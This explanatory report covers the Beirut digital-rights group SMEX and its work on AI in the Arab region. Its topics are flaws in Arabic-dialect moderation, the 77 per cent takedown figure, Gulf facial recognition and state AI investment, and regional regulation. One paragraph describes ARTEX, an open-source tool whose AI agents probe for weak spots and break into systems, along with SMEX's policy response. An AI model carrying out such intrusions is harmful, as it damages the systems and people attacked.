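# SMEX on artificial intelligence and automated systems in the Arab region

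## What SMEX is and its general view of AI

SMEX is a non-profit organisation in Beirut that campaigns for digital rights in West Asia and North Africa (WANA), the region others call the Middle East and North Africa. It began in 2008 as Social Media Exchange. Its executive director is Mohamad Najem, whom the civil-society directory Daleel Madani lists as a co-founder. Digital rights here means mainly free expression and privacy for people who use phones, networks and online platforms. Najem told Hannun (2023), in an interview for the research group MERIP, that the term used to refer to copyright. AI became part of SMEX's work because platforms use software to police Arabic posts and governments buy systems to watch or sort the people they govern.

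### Methods and money

Much of what SMEX knows about platforms comes from its help desk. Journalists, activists and ordinary users write in when a platform suspends their account or takes down their posts, or when someone breaks into their phone. Staff handled 1,517 cases in 2024 and took 578 of them directly to the social media companies, according to SMEX's *Annual Activity Report 2024* (2025). They closed 1,314 cases and fully resolved 565, fewer than half of those closed. Instagram and Facebook, both owned by Meta, accounted for about three quarters of all cases. The cases provide detail about what goes wrong and for whom, but they can't be used to measure how often platforms make mistakes, because they come only from people who have heard of SMEX and choose to write.

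The rest of SMEX's work is more conventional. In 2024 it published 14 research reports and 91 articles, trained 341 people in digital security, and examined 27 suspected attacks in a new forensics lab, finding spyware or other signs of trouble in ten. It lobbies companies through the MENA Alliance for Digital Rights, a network of 20 organisations that coordinates submissions to bodies such as Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions. SMEX also gave 25 grants to small groups that year. The report lists their total value as over $600,000 on one page and over $500,000 on another.

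SMEX's own funding is harder to trace. In its annual report, SMEX thanks "generous supporters" without naming them. The one funder on record is the European Union, which co-funds Civil Society Alliances for Digital Empowerment (CADE), a multi-country project in which SMEX is a partner.

SMEX has also run Bread&Net, an annual "unconference" where participants propose the sessions, since 2018. War forced the 2024 edition online, where 283 people took part. The 2025 edition returned to Beirut. Bread&Net counted 620 participants from 39 countries, while CADE (2025) put attendance at more than 550. AI was on the programme by 2022, when SMEX lists a session on how civil society in the region might campaign for ethical AI.

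### Automated moderation and biometric identification

Two technologies recur in SMEX's writing on AI, and both need a short explanation.

Automated moderation is the use of software to detect, remove, restrict or demote posts and advertisements. A platform can compare each upload with a store of files it has already banned. It can also run a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to score how likely each post is to break a rule. The platform removes posts that score above a threshold, and may show those just below it to fewer people or send them to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold catches more posts that break the rules but also removes more that do not (over-removal), while raising it leaves more forbidden posts up (under-removal). Reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier, trained on better examples. This is difficult for Arabic because people mostly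 post in regional dialects that differ from one another and from Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. SMEX has published several studies of Arabic moderation.

Biometrics are bodily traits that can single a person out, such as a face, an iris or a way of walking. Verification checks one claimed identity, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with the one its owner stored. Identification needs no claimed identity, because software compares a face with many stored records to find out whose it is. Software can do this with a camera without the person knowing. DW's *AI-enhanced identification* (2023) reports a case that shows the difference. In May 2023 Khalaf al-Romaithi flew from Turkey to Jordan on a Turkish passport. An iris scan at Amman airport indicated that he was an Emirati dissident whom a court in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had sentenced to 15 years in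 a mass trial. Jordan detained him, and he ended up in prison in the UAE. The director of an Emirati prisoners' group told DW that nobody was sure how Jordan had obtained his data.

The same error rate also has different effects in the two cases. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. A phone lock with that error rate is very safe, but a search of one million records will return about ten wrong people every time (1,000,000 × 1/100,000). If the person in front of the camera is not in the database, all the matches are wrong.

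### The 2023 overview

SMEX set out its general view of AI in Sarah Cupler's *A Brief Overview of AI Use in WANA*, published on 26 May 2023. Cupler was then a doctoral candidate at the University of Melbourne, working on the regulation of algorithms in policing. Global Voices ran a shorter version the next month under the name Culper (2023), apparently a misspelling, since SMEX spells it Cupler.

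Cupler first argues that almost every Arabic-speaking country in the region had an AI strategy and that these strategies gave very little thought to regulation. Most expressed concern that rules would stifle innovation. Jordan's 2020 policy assigned a ministerial committee to develop AI ethics but also warned of the drawbacks of regulating. Oman had written principles for its public sector and Dubai had set out its own in an "Ethical AI Toolkit", but nobody had to follow them.

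Cupler thinks governments can't rely on existing law, chiefly data protection law, to cover AI in the cases that matter most. She says data protection laws in the region usually contain clauses that let the state obtain personal data, so they protect people least against the state. They also permit processing that a contract makes necessary. Both points are plausible, but she cites no statutory clause for either, and her claim about what the region's laws usually contain is broad.

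She is more specific about liability. Under article 316 of the UAE's civil code, whoever controls an object is responsible for the harm it does. With a self-driving car, the person in the seat might be responsible, or might share responsibility with the system. An injured person could instead bring a claim against the maker of a defective product, but without standards for AI products, it is hard to say what counts as a defect and harder to prove that it caused the injury. Responsibility is also unclear in policing. Abu Dhabi's camera network uses machine learning on past records to forecast where crime will happen. Those records partly reflect where officers used to patrol, often poor or immigrant districts, so the forecasts lead officers back to the same places. If officers then detain the wrong person based on the software's output, no rule establishes who is responsible.

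Companies anywhere can cite trade secrecy when asked how a system works. Cupler argues that in WANA the lack of even minor accountability rules makes this information much harder to get, and that without it nobody can check what data a system uses or whether it respects privacy.

This is why public-sector use worries her most, even though she thought the Gulf's AI efforts were still mostly in business. State agencies deal with very vulnerable people and run services those people cannot do without. She gives the example of education in the UAE, where models predict which students will drop out and how employable graduates will be, partly from their socioeconomic background, so a student can be treated as a risk just for coming from a poor family. She also fears more broadly that AI will increase state power, especially in policing and surveillance.

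Cupler accepted that medical AI in the region mostly sped up work such as reading MRI scans, with human experts supervising. She worried that once systems started making recommendations, doctors would fall into automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine. The overview's most concrete demand was therefore that doctors be trained to second-guess the software, and that its false-positive rate (the share of healthy patients it flags as ill) and false-negative rate (the share of ill patients it misses) be published. A hospital needs both rates because a system can improve one by letting the other get worse. The demand is a good one, but Cupler does not say whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the health ministry should publish the rates, or whether they must come from local patients. Local data matters because a system can perform differently on a population it was not trained on.

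The overview is limited as evidence because it draws mostly on strategies and announced projects, and includes little about what happened to people once a system was running. Cupler herself noted that most research leaves out the human impact, and suggested collecting testimony in the Gulf. She also defines facial recognition as a form of authentication, which means verifying a claimed identity, but several of the uses that alarm her involve identification, such as the West Bank cameras that can recognise Palestinians who carry no ID.

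Some of it is out of date. Cupler wrote that most countries in the region were in a "preliminary phase" of AI use, which no longer describes the richest of them. The Saudi company Humain reached a deal to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's newest AI chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which still found Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Algeria and Morocco lagging. SMEX wrote about Gulf AI investment again in a 2025 article. Cupler also reported that Saudi Arabia had postponed full enforcement of its data protection law until 17 March 2023, but that date had passed two months before publication.

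Her central claim, that the region has no binding AI rules, has held up better. The clearest exception is Regulation 10 of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own civil and commercial law. The regulation dates from September 2023 and covers personal data processed by autonomous systems within the zone. The University of York counts it as the first of its kind in the Middle East. The UAE's national AI ethics principles were still non-binding when the Library of Congress (2024) reviewed them. Bahrain came closer to a general statute with a draft law in April 2024 that provided for licences, fines and civil liability, which Cupler had found missing. A year later, in *GCC: Navigating AI Regulations*, the law firm Bird & Bird could not say what had happened to the draft, and reported that Oman was also developing a binding instrument. Lebanon was still drafting its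 legislation in October 2026, when Ayyad (2026), in *Internet Governance Forum 2026* on SMEX's site, asked how the country could rush into AI legislation without enforcing its data protection law.

Cupler may understate how much the strategies differ. In *Middle East and North Africa*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation finds a mix of approaches, some centered on innovation and others on harm, and notes that the Gulf Cooperation Council has endorsed a common manual on AI ethics. The manual is only guidance, so it shows what governments have considered more than what anyone can enforce.

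SMEX wants binding rules that restrain states and companies, but it distrusts the laws that governments in the region are likely to write. Its response to ARTEX, an open-source hacking tool, shows this distrust. A user types in a goal, and ARTEX's AI agents look for weak spots and break in. After the FBI issued an alert about the tool, *ARTEX Didn't Invent New Attacks. It Ended Our Grace Period* (Ghandour, 2026) called on AI providers to detect and cut off such abuse and to publish what they find. But it opposed a ban on hacking tools, wider cybercrime laws and any restriction of open AI models. Ghandour argued that attackers already have their copies, while security researchers would obey a ban, and that governments in the region often use vaguely drafted laws to prosecute journalists and human rights defenders. SMEX's position on open models also has a drawback, because a provider can close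 an abusive account but cannot recall a model that someone has downloaded.

### Who would do the work

Later in 2023, the Tunisian researcher Afef Abrougui concluded in an essay for GenderIT, a feminist website on technology, that the region's advocates were far from prepared to monitor all these systems. Since the uprisings of 2011, they had dealt with one emergency after another, including repressive laws, internet shutdowns and surveillance. There were very few of them, they lacked money, and many were exhausted, in exile or in jail. She compared this with Europe, where one network, European Digital Rights, had 38 local organisations as members.

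Her second warning was about donors. After the 2016 American election, funders in Europe and North America put a lot of money into work on disinformation, and during the pandemic digital-rights groups in the region prioritised countering false claims about COVID-19, which Abrougui thought health organisations could have done. She feared the same would happen with AI. She proposed that the region's own groups draw up a shared AI agenda and that donors pay for staff and for time to learn.

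Abrougui's essay is testimony from someone with more than ten years in the field, and it contains no budgets or staff numbers. It is also not quite an outsider's view of SMEX. Abrougui cites Cupler's overview and praises SMEX's fellowship programme. GenderIT's *Afef Abrougui* presents her as the owner of Fair Tech, a consultancy in The Hague, but a biography at Ranking Digital Rights describes her as "currently leading research at SMEX". The biography is undated, so it is unclear whether she took that role before or after writing the essay.

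For *Fear as a Form of Governance* (Ismail, 2026), SMEX gathered accounts from 20 activists, journalists, lawyers and researchers on digital rights in Egypt, Iraq and Tunisia. It found that cuts to American foreign aid in 2025 had abruptly ended projects across the region, and that groups still lacked a lasting structure for comparing threats and planning together. SMEX has an interest in reporting this because it both raises and distributes grants, but the finding on funding matches what Abrougui described three years earlier.

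SMEX kept growing for a time, but AI accounted for a modest share of the growth. None of the four fellows it supported in 2024 had a project on AI. SMEX's report for that year groups its articles by theme, including war (16 per cent), free expression (15 per cent) and data privacy (12 per cent). AI appears within those themes, in articles on Israeli targeting and the Saudi pilgrimage. This could reflect the neglect Abrougui feared, but it is equally consistent with Cupler's advice that data protection was the easiest way into the subject. Abrougui later co-wrote a 57-page paper for Oxfam, *Artificial Intelligence and Social and Gender Justice Activism in MENA* (Abrougui and Mouwad, 2025), which covers the feminist and regional responses to AI that had begun to emerge.

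SMEX's work has since moved closer to AI policy through CADE, a project that trains civil-society groups to take part in internet governance, the meetings and institutions that set rules and standards for the network. SMEX's main study for the project, Abu Yahia (2026), *Civil Society Organizations' Engagement in Internet Governance Legal Frameworks*, looks at how groups in six Arab countries tried to shape cybercrime laws, and finds that they had limited influence. In its own summary, SMEX calls that influence "minimal and largely symbolic". In Jordan, SMEX and others wrote to the king asking him not to approve the 2023 cybercrime law. He approved it, and in 2024 the authorities brought more than 3,100 cases under it. Anyone trying to influence an AI law would be dealing with the same governments. Ayyad reports that at Lebanon's Internet Governance Forum in October 2026, SMEX's media programme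 manager, Abed Kataya, called for mandatory public consultation before any digital law or policy is adopted.

CADE's work now also includes building AI tools. Its partner DiploFoundation ran a course in which members of civil-society groups with no technical background made their own AI assistants, one of them trained on policy documents from the Global South, according to CADE (2026). Bread&Net then announced a MENA AI Hackathon for 8–9 October 2026, open to journalists, lawyers and officials as well as programmers, to work on local AI tools for internet governance. This work addresses one of Abrougui's complaints, since she had counted building tools and models as part of being ready for AI. Her question about donors remains open, because the hackathon is part of a project that the European Union co-funds and that has the same subject, internet governance. Nothing on record suggests that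 the EU chose the subject, but it is not the shared regional agenda she had asked for either.

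## Automated moderation of Arabic posts

SMEX argues that social media platforms fail Arabic speakers by removing posts that break no rule and leaving up abuse that clearly does. It made the case most fully in a 2026 article on women's safety online, which CADE's *Arabic-speaking women face growing online harms as platform moderation gaps persist* attributes to Mahmoud Elmasry. Elmasry partly blames the language, since companies probably train their software mostly on Modern Standard Arabic while people mostly post in dialect. He also blames companies for concentrating their moderation spending where regulators and advertisers are watching, mostly in English-speaking Western markets.

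There is evidence for both explanations, though it is uneven. Some of SMEX's own cases also suggest a third explanation, that the software correctly applied written platform rules forbidding the post.

### How software misreads dialect

A classifier does badly with words that were rare in its training examples, and can do worse with words that had a different meaning there. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, gives the harmless example of *qar'a*, which means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia.

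Haj Ahmed, Yew and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection*, examined the only public dataset of hate speech in Levantine Arabic, the dialects of Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. Its makers had searched Twitter for Lebanese politicians and events, so the examples are mostly Lebanese. A model trained on them may learn to treat *za'ran* ("thugs") as a strong insult, which it is in Lebanon but less so in Syria. It may also fail to recognize how strong an insult *shabbiha* is, a Syrian word for pro-regime militias. The model could therefore flag a mild Syrian post and miss a vicious one. Haj Ahmed and colleagues inferred this from the vocabulary and did not measure errors for each dialect.

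Many people write Arabic in Latin letters and numerals, which makes automated moderation harder. This practice, known as Arabizi, spread because some platforms did not support Arabic script. The name is often written "3rabizi", with the 3 standing for a consonant English lacks. A model trained on Arabic script does not recognize familiar words written this way. North Africans also switch between Arabic and French within a sentence, so a model for either language can process only part of it. Elswah found that training datasets contain too few examples of either practice.

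Users can also benefit when automated moderation handles dialect poorly. MARSA, a sexual health centre in Beirut, writes in Lebanese dialect instead of formal Arabic to reduce the chance of being flagged, according to a 2025 article for SMEX.

Elmasry writes that platforms have too little training data in Moroccan and Algerian dialects and that this causes systematic errors, citing a study by Elswah that the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington published. The study supports the first claim well. A language-technology researcher at a social media company told Elswah that many models trained on these dialects perform worse than those trained on standard Arabic because data is lacking. Others said that companies hire people to label posts in dialects they do not speak. The second claim goes further than Elswah's evidence, which consists of 14 interviews, five focus groups and a survey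 of 111 users. She did not measure error rates. About 41 per cent of the survey's respondents had had content removed or restricted, and most of them blamed politics. The study isn't fully independent of SMEX's work, because Afef Abrougui sat on its advisory committee and mentored SMEX's 2024 study.

Elswah's best evidence is about problems that a company could mostly fix with money, without any advance in software. Applicants for moderation jobs at outside contractors needed only moderate English and an interview, and training lasted about a month. They then received posts from any Arab country, whatever their own dialect. They earned the equivalent of $400–600 a month. One TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each.

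### The 77 per cent figure

Elmasry also writes that documents leaked from Meta in 2021 showed algorithms wrongly flagging non-violent Arabic content in about 77 per cent of cases "in some contexts". The Associated Press, which had the documents, attributed the figure to human moderators, who "flag inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77 percent of the time" (*Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, MPR News, 2021). Both accounts could describe one process, in which software selects posts and people confirm the choice, but the AP story does not give the sample, country or period behind the figure.

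The figure can't mean that Facebook treated 77 per cent of all harmless Arabic posts as terrorism. It makes sense only as the share of flagged posts that were harmless, and a system can reach a share like that while making few mistakes per post. Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Of a million posts, 1 per cent (10,000) break a rule. The software catches half of them, or 5,000, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 990,000, or 19,800. The platform removes everything flagged:

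19,800 ÷ (19,800 + 5,000) ≈ 80 per cent of removals are wrong.

The software correctly leaves up 98 per cent of the harmless posts, but four out of five removals are mistakes because harmless posts far outnumber forbidden ones. It also misses 5,000 forbidden posts, so users see both of the failures SMEX describes. If it wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of harmless posts instead of 2 per cent, the share of wrong removals would fall to about 28 per cent.

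The 77 per cent figure is therefore good evidence of what happened to people whose posts Facebook flagged, but weak evidence of how well anyone at Facebook read Arabic. Other evidence is easier to interpret. According to MPR News, Facebook recorded that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed, though people tend to appeal when they think they have a case. A review commissioned by Meta and quoted in The Intercept (2022) found its Arabic classifiers "likely less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than other dialects". The reviewers gave two reasons: the dialect is less common, and the training labels probably reproduced the mistakes of staff who lacked the language and cultural knowledge. This review is the best support for SMEX's argument about dialects because it concerns the software in use.

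### "From Sharing to Silence"

SMEX's main study of the subject covers posts about sexual and reproductive health. For *From Sharing to Silence*, SMEX (2024) surveyed 15 organisations and individuals, mostly in Lebanon, Jordan, Palestine, Iraq, Egypt and Tunisia. Five had never had content restricted, and SMEX then interviewed ten who had. Its policy staff separately assessed the rules of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, using indicators adapted from Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme that rates technology companies. The assessment covered content and advertising rules, appeals, published data on removals, and the handling of government and private requests.

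None of the five platforms had a dedicated policy on sexual and reproductive health. They dealt with it under rules on "adult" or "sexual" content, usually with exceptions for education and medicine that they did not always apply. All five offered appeals, but not against every kind of restriction, and none disclosed what part automation played in deciding appeals. Half the interviewees reported 15 to 20 restrictions on Facebook and Instagram in 2022.

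Advertising caused the most trouble. Facebook rejected an illustrated guide to pelvic-floor exercises from a Palestinian group, Muntada Al-Jensaneya, as an "adult product or service". It also rejected an infographic on pap smears, the screening test for cervical cancer, as "adult content". Four of the ten interviewees had lost access to at least one advertising account. Six believed that software issued the rejections. This is plausible, since Meta says it relies on automation and uses manual review "in some instances". Most rejected ads were approved after review, but the appeals took time.

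Some of the bans came from the platforms' advertising rules rather than from misreading. Google, which owns YouTube, did not allow ads for birth control or fertility products in most countries of the region, and X banned ads for non-prescription contraceptives in many of them. Meta banned ads that focus on sexual pleasure, so it may have been applying that rule when it rejected Muntada's ad about "sexual stimulants".

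SMEX concluded that platforms restrict Arabic content more harshly than similar content in English. Eight of the ten interviewees called the platforms' policies racist against Arabic, and Jeem, a media outlet on gender and sexuality, reported fewer restrictions on what it publishes in English. Jeem also described a post on feminist "resistance" to violence that had at most three likes after three hours and rose to 33 after staff deleted the word "resistance". This evidence consists of impressions and single cases. A test of the claim would have to publish the same material in both languages from similar accounts and count how often each version was restricted, which SMEX did not do.

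SMEX documented no case in which a platform acted on a demand from a government or other third party. The platforms' own rules are therefore the most likely cause in these cases, although users often can't tell who prompted a removal. The finding doesn't apply to political speech. A former Facebook policy head for the region told the Associated Press that Israeli agencies "flood our system" with takedown requests, according to MPR News.

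SMEX made ten recommendations to platforms:

- Audit how rules and enforcement affect sexual and reproductive health, including reports of bias against the region's languages and the shortcomings of AI in them.
- Define "adult", "sexual" and "inappropriate" content, and stop interpreting these terms so broadly.
- Train moderators to recognise health content, and have people review more of it.
- Apply the exceptions for educational, medical, scientific and artistic posts consistently, and extend them.
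- Review the strict advertising rules, and explain what part automation plays in rejecting ads.
- State the legal basis for each country's advertising bans.
- Tell users when a platform reduces the reach of a post or account, give the reason and allow an appeal.
- Pay for moderation teams that know the region, and train moderation software on its languages and dialects.
- Allow appeals against every kind of restriction, with human review of automated removals and a stated timeframe.
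- Stop people who repeatedly abuse the reporting tools from using them.

Three of the ten concern how well staff or software handle the region's languages, and a company could adopt the other seven without improving its software.

### What users reported in 2025

In an article SMEX published in 2025, Mariam Jabali, who founded the sexual-health initiative Inootha, said that a post can pass in English while the same post in Arabic "gets flagged or restricted". In the same article, however, Ghewa Nasr, who works in Arabic-language health media, said that engagement with a video series held steady until her team added English subtitles, after which views of the linked Instagram stories fell. She also said that a toolkit on access to menstrual products repeatedly failed Meta's ad review, with only a generic notice of a policy violation. Her colleagues had to go through Meta's designated contacts,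 and the delays made them miss the awareness days they had planned for.

Sandrine Atallah, a Lebanese physician, told SMEX that TikTok closed her account in 2021 after a mass reporting campaign and restored it in less than 24 hours. In its 2024 study, SMEX had quoted her complaining about a TikTok suspension in May 2022. Either there were two suspensions or one of the dates is wrong. A Jordanian creator told SMEX that, of two nearly identical videos, the one addressed to men got 15,000 views and the one addressed to women got 7,000. He blamed hidden restrictions, but his audience may have preferred the first video.

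Cases like these can show that a platform removed a particular post, what reason it gave and whether that reason fits its published rules, and screenshots strengthen the evidence. Like SMEX's help-desk cases, they can't show how often this happens. They also can't show whether platforms moderate other languages better, and they are weakest as evidence of reduced reach, because a user can see a view count fall but not the cause. Human Rights Watch (2021) had the same problem with Palestinian posts and could not establish, without the platforms' data, that every restriction was unjustified. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, a far larger set than SMEX's, but it gives no error rate because it leaves out the posts Facebook kept. Thomas (2025) reports that the problem extends beyond Arabic, as activists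 and healthcare providers made similar complaints about abortion information to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group.

In the 2026 article, Elmasry says a "2025 analysis by SMEX" found platforms systematically removing accurate Arabic health content but doing less to stop harmful content about women. He most likely means Stephanie Nasr's *New content moderation rules harm Arabic SRHR advocacy online*, which SMEX published on 1 September 2025 and which contains the interviews with Jabali and Ghewa Nasr. The SMEX piece opens with Instagram and TikTok flagging medical terms such as "contraception" and "menopause". But it consists of testimony and examples. It doesn't count removals or compare them with abuse left online, so it can't show that the removals are systematic or that platforms do less to stop harmful content.

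### Abuse that stays up

Elmasry's 2026 article is mostly about under-removal and is based on three cases. In October 2025 someone used AI to put the face of Aliya Nasif, an Iraqi member of parliament running for re-election, on a dancer's body and posted the clip to X as a sex scandal. The clip drew more than 150,000 views on one account alone. Fact-checkers showed that it was fake, but it stayed online.

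Ghada Oueiss, a Lebanese journalist at Al Jazeera, had private photographs stolen from her phone in 2020. Some circulated after being altered to make her look naked. Within a day, Twitter users had spread the material in more than 25,000 posts and replies. Oueiss reported it and said the response was too slow. SMEX stresses the role of Saudi-affiliated accounts that Twitter had verified, while the Wilson Center's *Securing a Digital Future for Women and Girls in MENA* describes a state-led campaign by bots.

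In Yemen, Amnesty International interviewed seven women whose images blackmailers had posted on Facebook. None knew how to file a complaint. Facebook removed the images in all seven cases only after a local organisation intervened.

These failures are serious, but none has been shown to involve software misreading a dialect. The Nasif clip was a manipulated video. SMEX reports that detection tools caught about half of the clearly abusive tweets aimed at Oueiss and missed harassment in images, videos and GIFs. The Yemeni women needed a way to complain that they could find and use. The three cases fit Elmasry's argument about investment much better than his argument about language.

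Elmasry wants the region to develop its own version of the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges platforms to explain removals, handle complaints and give researchers access to data. He credits the Act with getting platforms to reverse more than 50 million moderation decisions in two years. These reversals usually follow user complaints, so the number suggests that a legal right to complain has real effects. But SMEX's September 2025 article listed the same Act among the pressures that made enforcement inconsistent and often led to removals of Arabic health posts. A regional version would also depend on national definitions of illegal speech, which SMEX distrusts when governments write cybercrime laws. Elmasry proposes coordination among regulators and a role for civil society, but no safeguard against a regulator that wants more removals.

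### The platforms' answers

Facebook conceded part of the complaint in 2021, when it told the Associated Press that it had recruited more staff who knew local dialects and said of Arabic moderation, "We still have more work to do." When Amnesty sent Meta its findings on Yemen, the company replied that it could not answer in time and sent links to its public policies. On sexual-health content in general, Google told Medical Brief that it had updated its rules to allow ads for more products, and it encouraged groups to appeal. TikTok said that its guidelines applied to everyone and that creators could appeal.

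Meta's biggest concession was to relax its rule on the word *shaheed*, which means "martyr" and which Arabic speakers often use to honour the dead. SMEX reported that the word accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase under Meta's content rules. ECNL's *Overbroad removal of Arabic content under the guise of moderating terrorist content* (2023) explains that these removals were a matter of policy, not just software error, because Meta removed posts that used the word about anyone on its list of dangerous organisations and individuals. In March 2024 the Oversight Board advised Meta to end this blanket ban. That July, Meta agreed to remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a signal of violence, such as a picture of a weapon.

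The list itself remained. A former Meta employee told Elswah that the company had basically built it by combining American, European and British lists, carrying over their bias. In 2021 SMEX and other groups had asked Facebook to explain publicly how it adds names to the list, create a way to have names removed and disclose requests from states.

In January 2025 Meta loosened its hate speech rules and said it would limit automatic scanning to serious violations and wait for users to report lesser ones. It removed 33 per cent fewer posts worldwide in the first quarter, according to SMEX. These changes should reduce wrongful removals and leave more abuse online. But terrorism still counts as a serious violation, and the worst figures for Arabic in the leaked documents are for terrorism. The 33 per cent figure is also global, so it doesn't show whether Arabic speakers benefited.

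*Women, minorities, and human rights defenders among the most targeted online* (2025) reports that SMEX's help desk had so far that year received 279 cases from human rights defenders about platforms taking down their content, and 214 cases of online gender-based violence. Staff said that Meta could take up to 14 days to respond and now answered impersonation complaints with a form that rarely helped.

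Meta published its 2024 human rights report in December 2025. Dionysia Peppa, writing for SMEX the following month, called it "too little, too late" and accused the company of timing it strategically. The delay matters because Meta had already changed its rules at the start of 2025.

### Would better models help?

Elmasry cites research showing that large language models perform poorly in Arabic. This was a fair description of many models in 2025. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested 19 openly available models and found that they did substantially worse in dialects than in Modern Standard Arabic or English. Telling a model which dialect it was reading did not reliably improve its performance.

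More recent results vary widely between models. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), several models built for Arabic scored far below the best models tested. According to *Mizan* (2026), which introduces a test for Iraqi Arabic, high scores on the established Arabic leaderboards are a poor predictor of how well a model handles dialect, because those tests use only the standard language and the best models have reached the tests' ceiling.

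A model that understands a dialect may still moderate it poorly. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested how well models detect sexism in posts in several dialects. GPT-5.6 Terra could wrongly flag religious discussion of modesty and neutral debate about gender roles, while smaller models trained for the task could miss sexism phrased as advice or praise. Their overall scores could be similar, so a company comparing only those scores wouldn't know which kind of error to expect. The instructions caused some of the over-flagging, since a broader definition of sexism produced more false alarms. Researchers have also begun to test content safety dialect by dialect, as in *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026).

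A model that handles Lebanese Arabic well should be able to distinguish a pap smear diagram from pornography, and SMEX has separately argued for Arabic models built in the region. But a better model would also enforce the rules more effectively against people who now evade them, such as Lebanese educators who replace the word for menstruation with a moon emoji. It would not change Google's ban on contraceptive ads or help a woman in Aden who cannot find the complaint form.

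SMEX has not settled on how much automation it wants. In 2024 it asked companies to train their moderation AI on dialects. A year later Zeinab Ismail of SMEX said companies should move away from automation or AI and employ moderators from across the region. A moderator who reviews 170 videos a day would need about 5,900 working days to review a million, so some automation seems unavoidable at the scale of these platforms.

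*What Majority Labels Hide* recommends reporting results for each dialect separately and stating whether a system tends to flag too much or too little. The audits SMEX wants would look into bias against dialects, but SMEX has not asked companies to publish these error rates.

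## Facial recognition and state AI programmes in the Gulf

SMEX's criticism of Gulf governments differs from its criticism of platforms because these governments fund and use AI and also run the police. In a 2025 article on AI investment in the GCC states, SMEX argues that the danger comes from who owns the technology and controls its use, especially where the state criminalises dissent and faces no independent oversight. It writes that AI itself "is not inherently problematic".

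SMEX based the article on news reports, research papers and investment announcements. Its researchers didn't interview anyone or see internal documents. They compared figures across outlets where they could, and SMEX warns that some sums are approximate. Research of this kind can show who has promised to invest in what, but not which systems the police have installed or whom they have used them on.

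### Who is investing

Most of the money SMEX traces comes from the state or from companies close to it.

| Investor | Sum | What the sum is |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi authorities | $14.9 billion | AI initiatives announced at LEAP 2025, a conference in Riyadh |
| Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund | $40 billion | Fund for AI |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm founded in 2024 | $100 billion | Assets it aims to manage |
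| Microsoft | $1.5 billion | Investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company |
| Prosperity7, a Saudi fund | $400 million | Investment in Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer |
| Qatar Investment Authority | $250 million | Investment in Builder.ai, a London software company |
| Alibaba | $238 million | Cloud computing deal with Saudi Telecom |

Some of these figures are targets and others are completed deals, so adding them up would mean little. The private sector is small by comparison. SMEX puts investment in AI start-ups across the Middle East at $700 million as of November 2024, less than a twentieth of what Saudi authorities announced at one conference.

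SMEX's best evidence about who controls state AI programmes is that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, also chairs G42, a company that works on health data, cloud computing and surveillance. SMEX also links G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that Emirati authorities allegedly used to monitor its users. Foreign partners have some influence too, since G42 has reportedly reduced its ties with Chinese technology firms under international pressure.

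### From Pegasus to facial recognition

SMEX distrusts these states mainly because they have used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group that secretly takes over a phone. The targets SMEX lists include Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights defender now in prison; the Saudi women's rights activist Loujain al-Hathloul; and activists from two Bahraini human rights groups. SMEX also reports that Pegasus was used to monitor the fiancée and associates of Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist murdered in Istanbul in 2018.

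Gulf states used a powerful tool against their critics, and no independent body stopped them. The same states are now buying systems for facial recognition and predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. SMEX therefore expects them to use these systems in the same way, on many more people and with less chance of anyone noticing.

Pegasus is good evidence of what these governments are willing to do, but weaker evidence for SMEX's claim about ownership, because a foreign company made the spyware and the Gulf states were only its customers. Control over how the spyware was used mattered more than who owned it, and a law restricting what police may do would address how a system is used, whoever owns it.

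Pegasus also has to be aimed at individual phones, where it can leave traces that a forensics lab can find, while a camera network can record everyone who walks past and leaves nothing on their phones. Abuse of facial recognition would therefore be harder to prove, which may be why SMEX's article contains no case of Gulf police using it to find a critic. The arrest of Khalaf al-Romaithi after an iris scan in Amman comes closer, but it happened at a Jordanian border rather than in the Gulf.

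SMEX's example of a system already in use is Oyoon ("eyes" in Arabic), which Dubai Police launched in 2018. It applies facial recognition, number-plate reading and behavioural analysis to live footage from streets, public transport and commercial areas. SMEX says the programme reached its target of 300,000 cameras by 2023. In a city of about 3.6 million people, that would be one camera for every 12 residents. The figure looks like an official target that SMEX reports as met rather than an independent count. SMEX doesn't say how many of the cameras recognise faces, or how many belong to the police and how many to businesses whose footage the police can see. Those numbers would be a better measure of how closely Dubai can follow a person than the total is.

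Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* describes the same approach across the UAE, where authorities use biometric data and predictive analytics to flag "suspicious" behaviour, and the state alone decides what counts as responsible conduct. SMEX worries about NEOM, a planned $500 billion city in Saudi Arabia. The advocacy group ECDHR's *The Gulf's Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance* cites a 2025 report that NEOM's control centre combines cameras, sensors and biometric gates to map behaviour and detect "anomalies". Much of SMEX's concern is about plans for NEOM, so it isn't yet evidence of how police treat residents.

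The American group EFF gives a similar account in *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (2026). EFF writes that the governments that bought surveillance tools after the 2011 uprisings went on to build a system meant to let them see as much as possible as early as possible. It also stresses the vague cybercrime and public-order laws that came with the tools.

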